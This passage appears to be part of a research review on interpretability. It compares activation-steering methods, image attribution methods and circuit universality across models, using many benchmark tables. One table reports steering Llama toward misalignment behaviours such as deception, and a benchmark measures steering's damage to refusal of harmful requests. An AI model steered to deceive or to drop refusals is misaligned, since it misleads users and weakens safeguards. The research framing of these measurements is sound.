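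The table shows scores averaged over the two layers of each model. DiffMean is the difference-of-means vector described above. LoRA and LoReFT are lightweight fine-tuning methods, and ReFT-r1 trains one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection, 2B | Detection, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | – | – |
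| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | – | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| DiffMean | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| SAE features | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The eleven methods with steering scores in both models rank in the same order in each (rho = 1.00). Even between single layers, rho never falls below 0.96. The gaps between methods are less stable. ReFT-r1 scores 0.14 below prompting in the smaller model and 0.56 below it in the larger one, mainly because prompting improves so much with model size.

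On detection, rho is 0.80 over all twelve methods but exactly 0 among the top seven. The same seven methods lead in both models, with scores within about 0.06 of one another, but their order changes. Prompting moves from seventh to first, probably because the concepts and texts differ between the two models. This move is little evidence about Gemma, since "prompting" in this task means asking the outside judge model to rate each passage.

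The linear probe is among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering, so the two tasks need separate rankings.

### How much of the SAEs' low rank was the set-up?

AxBench used automatically written labels to match concepts to SAE features, and these labels mostly describe the text that activates a feature. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that a feature's effect on the model's output can differ from the text that activates it. For example, one Gemma-2 feature activates on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school".

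They select features by their effect instead:

1. List the tokens that the feature's direction favours most when projected straight onto the vocabulary.
2. Amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,".
3. Measure how likely the best-placed of those tokens becomes, and discard the feature if the resulting score is below a threshold.

Their results for Gemma-2 9B, next to the AxBench scores, look like a large change in rank:

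| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, AxBench | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE features, rerun without the filter | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE features, rerun with the strictest filter | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| DiffMean, AxBench | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| ReFT-r1, AxBench | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Prompting, AxBench | 1.08 | 1.07 |

With the filter, SAE features overtake DiffMean at both layers and ReFT-r1 at layer 31. The filter accounts for most of the improvement over AxBench at layer 20, but at layer 31 three quarters of the improvement was there without it. Arad and colleagues also used different instructions and a different judge model, and they did not rerun the competing methods, which might have gained as much from the same changes. The filtered score covers only the features that pass, while the other methods were scored on every concept. Whether SAEs outrank ReFT-r1 remains open until someone scores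 both on the same concepts with the same judge.

Better labels may matter as much as better selection. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features in Gemma-2 9B to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the strength for each feature. Their features came close to LoRA's AxBench score on several forums but scored below prompting. Adding the effect-based filter helped only a little. Prompting also scored higher with their labels than with the original ones, which suggests that some of the gain came from simpler concepts.

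*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that picking the features most strongly associated with a behaviour is suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. The choice of layer also matters. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of features at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model needed more strength than the tested maximum, compared with 46% at layer 36. Arad and colleagues, however, found the features with the strongest effects on output mostly in later layers. An SAE's rank at one layer therefore does not reliably predict its rank at another.

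### A reversal between Llama 8B and 70B

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a written request into changes to SAE features. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to answer 171 multiple-choice exam questions in 14 styles, such as humorous or empathetic. A judge model rated each answer on its coherence and how well it showed the requested style.

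| Model and measure | No request | Prompting | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 8B, exam accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| 70B, exam accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Combining prompting with steering changes behaviour most in the 8B model, but steering alone changes it most in the 70B model. Each average covers 2,394 answers, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of at most about 0.07, even if the ratings are as spread out as the scale allows. The gap of 0.24 in the 70B model is therefore probably not due to noise in individual answers. It could still depend on which styles were chosen, since there were only 14. The models differ in version as well as size, so size may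 not be the cause of the difference in ranking.

In both models, prompting does best on coherence and accuracy, combining prompting with steering comes second, and steering alone does worst. Someone who wants useful answers in a given style would choose prompting at either model size, even though it changes the style only slightly.

### Counting side effects

AxBench penalises broken or irrelevant text but not, for example, worse mathematics. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced SteerScope, a benchmark that also measures such side effects. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Besides the strength of the concept, they measured eleven side effects, including changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests.

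The table lists selected methods by their gain over the unsteered model on the AxBench-style score. Ranks are out of 24 entries, including one random control. A-PSR learns a direction and adjusts its strength for each token, at every layer. S-PSR does the same at a single layer. SSV is a vector trained to make example answers more likely.

| Method | Gain in 2B (rank) | Gain in 9B (rank) |
|---|---|---|
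| A-PSR | 0.95 (1) | 1.18 (1) |
| LoReFT | 0.88 (2) | 0.92 (5) |
| Prompting | 0.84 (3) | 1.03 (2) |
| LoRA | 0.80 (4) | 0.69 (9) |
| SSV | 0.36 (11) | 0.06 (19) |
| S-PSR | 0.32 (12) | 0.93 (4) |
| DiffMean | 0.22 (13) | 0.35 (12) |
| SAE features | 0.07 (16) | 0.08 (17) |

A-PSR beats prompting in both models on this older kind of score, but it has no clear lead when side effects are counted. At its chosen strength, A-PSR worsened the eleven measures by an average of 11% of their range in the 2B model and 12% in the 9B model. No activation steering method in either model expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage.

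This doesn't make prompting better overall, because A-PSR still has the stronger effect. The choice depends on how much damage one will accept for a stronger effect. To check whether their result depends on weighting all eleven side effects equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both effect and damage. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, that share fell to 89% in the 2B model and 92% in the 9B model.

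A-PSR's lead also depends on the amount of training data. The results in the table use 144 labelled examples per concept. In a separate test with 24 examples per concept, prompting ranked first in both models, with gains of 0.79 against 0.63 in the 2B model and 1.06 against 0.91 in the 9B model.

Over all 24 entries, rho between the two models is 0.87, but it is only 0.54 among the 13 that gained at least 0.1 in the 2B model. Much of the overall agreement therefore comes from methods that are weak in both models. The rankings may differ partly because Yang and colleagues applied single-layer methods at layer 20 in both models, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% through the 9B model. This would fit with S-PSR, a single-layer method, rising from twelfth to fourth while A-PSR, which works at every layer, stayed first. However, SSV is also a single-layer method, and it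 fell from eleventh to nineteenth.

### Other model families and behaviours

Both Gemma comparisons stay within one model family, while *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers three. It compares CAA, which averages contrasting examples much as DiffMean does, with ITI, which derives a direction in another way, and PCA, which uses the main axis of variation in the activations. Each score is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model picks the target answer.

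| Behaviour and method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, CAA | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Hallucination, ITI | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Hallucination, PCA | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Refusal, CAA | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Refusal, ITI | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Refusal, PCA | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

On hallucination, ITI leads in both Llama models and CAA leads in Qwen and Gemma. In Gemma, the best method also changes with the behaviour. Most of these reversals are weak evidence. Every score is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests a test of only 50 questions, and with so few, a gap of 0.10 is not much more than one standard error. ITI's lead of 0.20 on refusal in Gemma is about two standard errors. PCA never comes first, and its deficit on hallucination in Llama-2 7B is far too large to be noise.

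As with Llama 8B and 70B, the ranking by side effects is more stable. In the refusal tests, CAA met the benchmark's standard for preserving general abilities in all four models, while ITI met it in none.

The behaviour can matter more than any of these differences between methods. Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with a judge model rating each from 0 to 100:

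| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify a tendency the model already has but is poor at supplying the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Steering's leads on the first two types are small and came with a large loss of quality. Across all behaviours, coherence averaged 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Bas and Novak built every vector at layer 15, so a different layer might have narrowed the gap on public figures.

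### Which orderings recur

AxBench and SteerScope both find that, in both sizes of Gemma-2, prompting steers better than DiffMean, which steers better than SAE features chosen by their labels. Prompting's smaller side effects also appear in Llama 8B and 70B. These are the safest results to generalize to other models, although nobody has tested the SAE result in other models with features selected by their effect on the output.

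The order of the top trained methods varies, as does the order of CAA and ITI. Rankings can change even when the model and layer stay the same. At layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B, SSV came last in AxBench with a score of 0.001, but in SteerScope it gained 0.36 and finished ahead of DiffMean. The two benchmarks used different training examples and settings, so researchers should check that a method is set up in the same way before attributing a change in its rank to a new model.

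## Did rankings of attribution methods hold across image classifiers?

Rankings of attribution methods often changed between image classifiers, even when all the classifiers were convolutional networks, which detect patterns by sliding small filters over an image. They changed much less between checkpoints of one training run. Image attribution is an older field than circuit discovery, and its largest direct test of ranking stability covers 26 settings, compared with eleven in the circuit benchmark of Mueller and colleagues.

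### Heatmaps and the deletion test

Attribution methods differ in how they score an image's pixels to make a heatmap, also called a saliency map. The simplest method, Saliency, uses the size of the gradient, which is how fast the predicted class's score changes with the pixel's value. Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by that value. Integrated Gradients, which EAP-IG is based on, averages the gradient over several images between a blank one and the original. Grad-CAM uses the network's last layer of filters instead of the pixels. It weights each filter's activations by their average gradient, adds them up and stretches the coarse result, often a 7 × 7 grid, over the image.

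In the deletion test, researchers remove pixels in order of their supposed importance, usually by painting them a fixed colour. A fast fall in accuracy is good if they start with the most relevant pixels, and a slow one if they start with the least relevant. The two versions can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Accuracy after removing | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
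| Most relevant first, method A | 60% | 40% | 20% | 40% | A |
| Most relevant first, method B | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% | |
| Least relevant first, method A | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% | |
| Least relevant first, method B | 85% | 80% | 75% | 80% | B |

Method A is better at finding the pixels that matter most, and method B at finding those that matter least.

### Eight methods in 26 settings

Duan and colleagues' benchmark, Meta-Rank, covers six convolutional networks and four datasets of aerial views, food, everyday objects and scenes. They ran both versions of the test on 13 model-dataset pairs, for 26 test cases. They tested Saliency, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and five methods that change how the backward pass works or combine it with Grad-CAM.

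They measured stability by calculating rho between the rankings for three of the networks (ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19) on three of the datasets. They call a rho above 0.8 strong.

| What changes | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Order of removal | 9 | 0 |

Both strong correlations between models come from the same pair, ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on food pictures, once for each order of removal.

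The threshold is strict, however. If one of eight methods drops from first to fifth and the others keep their order, rho falls to 0.76. Many of the other comparisons may therefore involve only a few methods changing places. Some changes are still large. Guided Backpropagation did very well in VGG-19 on ImageNet, the dataset of everyday objects, but came third from last in the same network on food images.

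Duan and colleagues give an example of how rankings compare across checkpoints, using a ResNet-18 trained on aerial images. With either order of removal, the ranking after 200 epochs (passes through the training data) differed in only one respect from the rankings after 100 and 150, and slightly more from the ranking after 50. This makes it less likely that the changes in ranking between models are just noise in the scores, since such noise should also have reshuffled the rankings between checkpoints.

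Comparing checkpoints is an easy test of stability, because the learning rate fell during training and later checkpoints therefore probably had similar weights. Retraining the same architecture from a new random start would be more informative, because it would show whether a ranking holds for the architecture or only for one trained network.

### What one leaderboard hides

Meta-Rank merges the 26 rankings by counting wins. If $P$ is the share of cases in which method $p$ ranks above method $q$, their scores $\kappa$ should satisfy

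$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If one method beats another in 20 of 26 cases, its score should be higher by log(20/6), or 1.20. Eight methods form 28 pairs, and each pair gives one such equation, so the eight scores can usually fit them only approximately. The last column below converts each gap in scores back into a chance of winning.

| Method | Score | Implied chance of beating the next method |
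|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 2.32 | 56% |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 | 73% |
| DeepLift | 1.08 | 76% |
| Saliency | −0.05 | 54% |
| LRP | −0.22 | 51% |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.26 | 67% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 95% |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 | – |

The tiers are more reliable than the exact order. Deconvolution almost always ranks last, but the order of the top two methods is close to random, as is the order of the middle three.

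The leaderboard does not show which method suits a particular model. It can also hide cycles, because if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A by the same margin, the best fit gives all three the same score. Aerial images account for 10 of the 26 cases and scenes for 4, so a different mix could reorder methods with similar scores.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Removing pixels creates images unlike any in the training data, so accuracy may fall because the images are unfamiliar to the model rather than because they have lost important information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed that this effect can be large in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet images, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached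 63.53%.

The remove and retrain (ROAR) test deletes the pixels that an attribution method rates as most important from both the training and test images, then trains a new network from scratch. The training was repeated five times for each method and level of removal. On all three datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random.

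SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both add random noise to 15 copies of the image and compute a heatmap for each. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, was no better than random.

These tiers held across datasets, but the top-ranked method changed. The two successful methods worked best with plain gradients on ImageNet and food pictures, and with Guided Backpropagation on bird pictures. Hooker and colleagues used only ResNet-50, so their results don't show whether the rankings are stable across architectures.

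Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) object in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that ROAR tests a retrained network, not the original model. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by their ears. If it is retrained on images with the ears removed, it can learn to use the tail, and its accuracy barely falls even though the heatmap was right about the original. They left ROAR out of their comparison on eight datasets and found that results on one dataset need not carry over to another.

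ROAR scores can also improve when a heatmap gains no information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished heatmaps without using the model or the data, and the scores often rose because the test favours blurry heatmaps. They saw the same pattern in ROAD, a later test that avoids retraining by filling in removed pixels with noisy estimates. ROAD did not make rankings stable either. When Duan and colleagues used it on two model-dataset pairs with both orders of removal, none of the correlations were strong.

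### Twenty metrics and a more hopeful result

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 methods on 20 metrics. Its benchmark, LATEC, covers images, 3D scans and point clouds, with three architectures and three datasets for each, and 7,560 combinations in total. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, and they often conflict.

Occlusion's rank depends heavily on the metric used to evaluate it. The method covers one patch of the image at a time and records the drop in the class score. On images, it ranks third of 17 methods by a metric that removes patches, but sixteenth by one that removes pixels in much finer steps. Occlusion has an advantage on the patch metric because the two do almost the same thing.

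Klein and colleagues nevertheless conclude that rankings typically generalise well across datasets and architectures, except for those of LRP and the Grad-CAM family. This seems to contradict Meta-Rank, partly because the two papers judge agreement differently. Klein and colleagues' average faithfulness ranks on images give a rho of 0.72 between convolutional networks and a vision transformer, for the 14 methods that work on both. They describe such differences as minor, while Duan and colleagues would not call the correlation strong. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, falls from fourth to eleventh, and without it rho is 0.83. Expected Gradients, which averages gradients over several starting images, ranks first in both.

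Averaging also explains some of the difference. Each of these ranks combines eleven metrics and three datasets, so reversals in single settings partly cancel out. Someone with one model, one dataset and one metric should expect less agreement.

Even averaged rankings can differ between benchmarks. For the six methods that appear in both Meta-Rank and LATEC, the order in Meta-Rank correlates only weakly with the faithfulness order for convolutional networks in LATEC (rho = 0.35). Input×Gradient is first of the six in Meta-Rank and fourth in LATEC. The two benchmarks use different images and metrics, and LATEC keeps only positive attributions, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. LATEC also found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad, although VarGrad was one of the two best methods under ROAR.

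### Vision transformers

Meta-Rank leaves out vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformer designs in *Does Explainability Transfer?*. They used the same 1,000 images for every model and checked whether the brightest pixel of each heatmap fell inside a box around the object. The average rho between two models' rankings was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), which is clearly better than chance but far from a stable ranking.

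The box is a lenient target, because a random point falls inside it about 60% of the time. They therefore also measured how much of the heatmap lies on the object's exact outline, for six methods. In these three models, the scores were:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
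| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Saliency | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Rho with ResNet-50 | – | 0.82 | −0.09 |

The ranking on ResNet-50 holds well on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, but not on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute. The two Grad-CAM methods account for nearly all of the difference. The other four methods rank in the same order on ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, apart from a tie, and VarGrad ranks first or ties for first among those four on all eight models. This fits LATEC's finding that the Grad-CAM family is an exception.

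The eight models also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so architecture may not explain every change in the rankings. More importantly, the test gives higher scores to heatmaps that highlight the object, even if the classifier relied on the background. Nishankar and colleagues also tried Faithfulness Correlation, which compares pixel scores with the change in output when pixels are removed, but its results did not differ significantly between methods (p = 0.57).

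*HiLRP* (2026) reports that each of 14 earlier methods fails on at least one family among ten architectures. It gives exactly the same range of Faithfulness Correlation scores as the other paper, from −0.072 to 0.085, so the two probably share data and should not count as independent evidence.

### Chest X-rays: ranking models instead of methods

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much a model's heatmaps change during training. They trained three convolutional networks to classify chest X-rays, first with most layers frozen and then with layers unfrozen. For 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly in both phases, they compared the heatmaps from before and after unfreezing by dividing the area highlighted in both by the area highlighted in either.

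| Attribution method | InceptionV3 | DenseNet201 | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.777 | 0.699 | 0.519 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.643 | 0.690 | 0.383 |

Heatmaps are most stable for InceptionV3 when made with LayerCAM, but for DenseNet201 when made with Grad-CAM++. The ranking of models therefore depends on the method, which isn't direct evidence that rankings of methods are unstable. LayerCAM scores higher for stability than Grad-CAM++ in all three models, although its lead in DenseNet201 is tiny. A higher score doesn't make it the better method, because a faithful heatmap should change if the model starts to rely on different parts of the image.

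The study adds a clear case in which the effect of the method depends on the model. Switching from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++ lowers the score by 0.134 in InceptionV3 but by only 0.009 in DenseNet201. An uneven effect of this size could easily reverse the order of two methods with closer scores. The heatmaps also changed considerably between the two phases, so the stable rankings that Duan and colleagues found across checkpoints don't imply that individual explanations stay the same.

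### What carries over to language models

A heatmap may show that a classifier relied on a dog's ears, but it does not show which filters detected them or how later layers used the result. The best attribution method for images could therefore be a poor guide to the best circuit method, even though Integrated Gradients (an attribution method) and EAP-IG (a circuit method) share much of their mathematics.

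The problems with removal carry over to language models. Setting activations to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, much as painting over pixels creates unfamiliar images. Counterfactual activations reduce this problem because they come from a real sentence. Retraining would be a poor solution for circuits, since the new model might perform the task differently.

The correlations are harder to transfer to language models. The architectures of GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama are much more alike than those of ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which could make rankings of circuit methods more stable. But Duan and colleagues found that rankings changed often even among convolutional networks. The checkpoint result would be easy to test directly, because the Pythia language models have many published checkpoints from each training run. Researchers could rank EAP, EAP-IG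 and the node methods at each one.

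## Do different models perform a task by the same mechanism?

Different models often perform a simple task using the same broad steps, but the components that carry them out vary, even between two training runs of one architecture. Most of the evidence comes from easy tasks in small models. A shared mechanism would let researchers apply an explanation of one model to another, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable ranking of interpretability methods.

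### From convergent learning to universality

Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked in *Convergent Learning* (2015) whether separately trained networks learn the same representations. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues summarise the answer in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024): networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same basis vectors, much as two maps of the same city can have grid lines at different angles.

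In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed more generally that features are the basic units of a network, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. Their examples included curve detectors, which appear in the early layers of many image models. If this universality held completely, researchers could compile one catalog of features and use it to identify the parts of any new model, but if it mostly failed, they would have to study the most important models one at a time.

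*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong universality from weak universality. Under strong universality, models trained in similar ways all learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they follow the same principles, but each implements them in its own, somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

Gurnee and colleagues divide the question more finely. Two networks trained to sort lists may produce the same outputs, follow the same sorting algorithm, hold the same information in their activations, or contain individual components with the same specialised functions. They can produce the same outputs and follow the same algorithm without having any matching neurons.

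### The same steps in Pythia, with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens and has 154 saved checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

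Individual attention heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head promoted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour late in training, just as a head six layers later gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly the same.

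Tigges and colleagues also checked whether the algorithm had changed. They worked out how the 160-million-parameter model performs IOI at the end of training, then measured how much each step mattered at earlier checkpoints and in larger models. Each step's score is the effect of disrupting the heads responsible for it, divided by the effect of disrupting all the heads that could have contributed to it. If disrupting the responsible heads lowers the logit difference by 1.4 and disrupting all the candidates lowers it by 2.0, the score is 70%. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly determine the answer. They did not shift sharply when heads changed functions.

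This is good evidence that the models share an algorithm for IOI, but their circuits are not identical. A score of 50% means that other heads account for half of the effect. The 160-million-parameter model also doesn't use the duplicate-token heads that the larger models use. In GPT-2 Small, some heads lower the score of the right name, whereas similar heads in Pythia lower the score of the wrong name, which helps the model. Scoring circuit methods in Pythia by how many of GPT-2's known head types they find would therefore be a mistake, because a method could lose points for correctly leaving out a type that the model doesn't use.

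Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and number of circuit nodes of 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. Giving every method a fixed number of nodes, as Seth and colleagues did in GPT-2 Small, would therefore be more restrictive in a larger model.

All the Pythia models share a design and training data, and Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm only on IOI. They think harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, may well show different trends.

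### When components appear, and where

Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it, meet four of Trott's five criteria for a shared mechanism. They appear in models of various sizes, emerge along similar trajectories during training, tend to sit at similar relative depths, and work with another head that attends to the previous token. The fifth criterion is that the heads occupy a similar region of weight space. Trott requires a shared function before calling two circuits the same, and treats the other criteria as additional evidence.

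Trott tested whether attention heads that attend to the preceding token emerge at the same time and in the same position across models. He used nine training seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured the heads' attention on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints. In every size, the heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score.

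The heads' locations were much less consistent. Even in the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly.

The average correlation between two training curves was 0.99 within one model size and 0.95 between sizes. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that rise at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not how they affect the output, so the test can't show that they perform the same function.

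### A larger GPT-2, a second task and a 70-billion-parameter model

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked in GPT-2 Medium for the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small. They found every type of head from the original circuit, but one type behaved differently. In GPT-2 Small, "negative" heads attend to all the names and lower their scores, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. The one active negative head in GPT-2 Medium attends only to the repeated name and lowers its score. This head contributes more to the right answer than any other.

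They also compared IOI with another task in the same model, where the model has to name the colour of one of three objects. Of the 32 heads among the most important 2% for either task, 25 were important for both. In the colour task, the model uses heads that collect information about the object in question instead of the heads that suppress the repeated name.

Merullo and colleagues went beyond measuring overlap and intervened on four heads that were active but unhelpful in the colour task. When they made these heads behave as they do in IOI, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads responded as the IOI circuit predicted. High overlap alone could mean that both circuits contain general-purpose components, as the EAP-IG circuits of Li and Subramani seem to, but that would not easily explain how the later heads responded.

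*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studies how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Using activation patching and other standard tools, it identifies a small set of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons that produce the letter. Some heads seemed to represent an option's place in the list, but this only partly explained their behaviour when the letters were randomised.

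The heads that collect information in GPT-2 Medium's colour task resemble heads in Chinchilla closely enough that Merullo and colleagues gave them the same name. This suggests that some parts recur across models of very different sizes, but the comparison is qualitative and does not establish that the two models share a complete algorithm.

### Do models share individual neurons?

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, which should make matches more likely. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other models whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They then calculated its excess correlation by subtracting a baseline, the best correlation after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer. For example, a neuron whose best matches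 averaged 0.80 against a baseline of 0.25 would have an excess correlation of 0.55.

They called a neuron universal if this number exceeded 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 Small. They acknowledge that the cutoff is arbitrary, but a small share under such favourable conditions is strong evidence against universality at the level of neurons.

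The neurons that do match seem to matter to the models' predictions, and they usually have a clear interpretation, such as firing when the previous token contains a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models and found that more than 80% remained universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly increased the models' prediction error.

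Two models can have few matching neurons and still represent largely the same information, because a concept need not line up with one neuron. This fits the result of Li, Yosinski and colleagues about subspaces. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes further and predicts that representations become more alike as models grow and train on more data. Trott points out that his larger models had more similar training curves, which is possibly consistent with this prediction. Still, two models could represent cities in a similar arrangement and use that information in different computations.

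### SAE features differ even within one model

Comparing models by their SAE features instead of their neurons is difficult because SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data and changed only the SAE's random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were larger.

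Each comparison used SAEs trained on the same language model, so these differences are not evidence against universality. They show that counting shared SAE features can't settle the question. If two SAEs for one model share only 42% of their features, SAEs for two different models could share just as few even if the models had learned exactly the same things.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, explain much of this instability. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear under another seed. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

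However, the unstable features together occupied a region of activation space that recurred across seeds, so they were not just noise. Each SAE divided that region into features differently. This supports the older finding that networks share subspaces but not basis vectors, although the networks compared here are SAEs for one language model.

More training data reduces the disagreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Gemma-2 2B SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference with much less data. But more data alone probably won't eliminate the disagreement, since Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs still disagreed after training on 8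 billion tokens.

Ghosh and colleagues also cite Lan and colleagues, who found that SAE features span similar spaces even in different language models. Researchers now largely agree that individual SAE features depend on the seed, and the case for universality rests on the spaces that the features span together.

### Networks that learn the same algebra

Small networks trained on mathematical problems allow a stricter test, because researchers can often work out the whole algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine members of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. One group was the 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

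The networks solve this by matrix multiplication. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each reordering $a$ so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. The network looks up the matrices for its inputs $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\text{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

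where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix.

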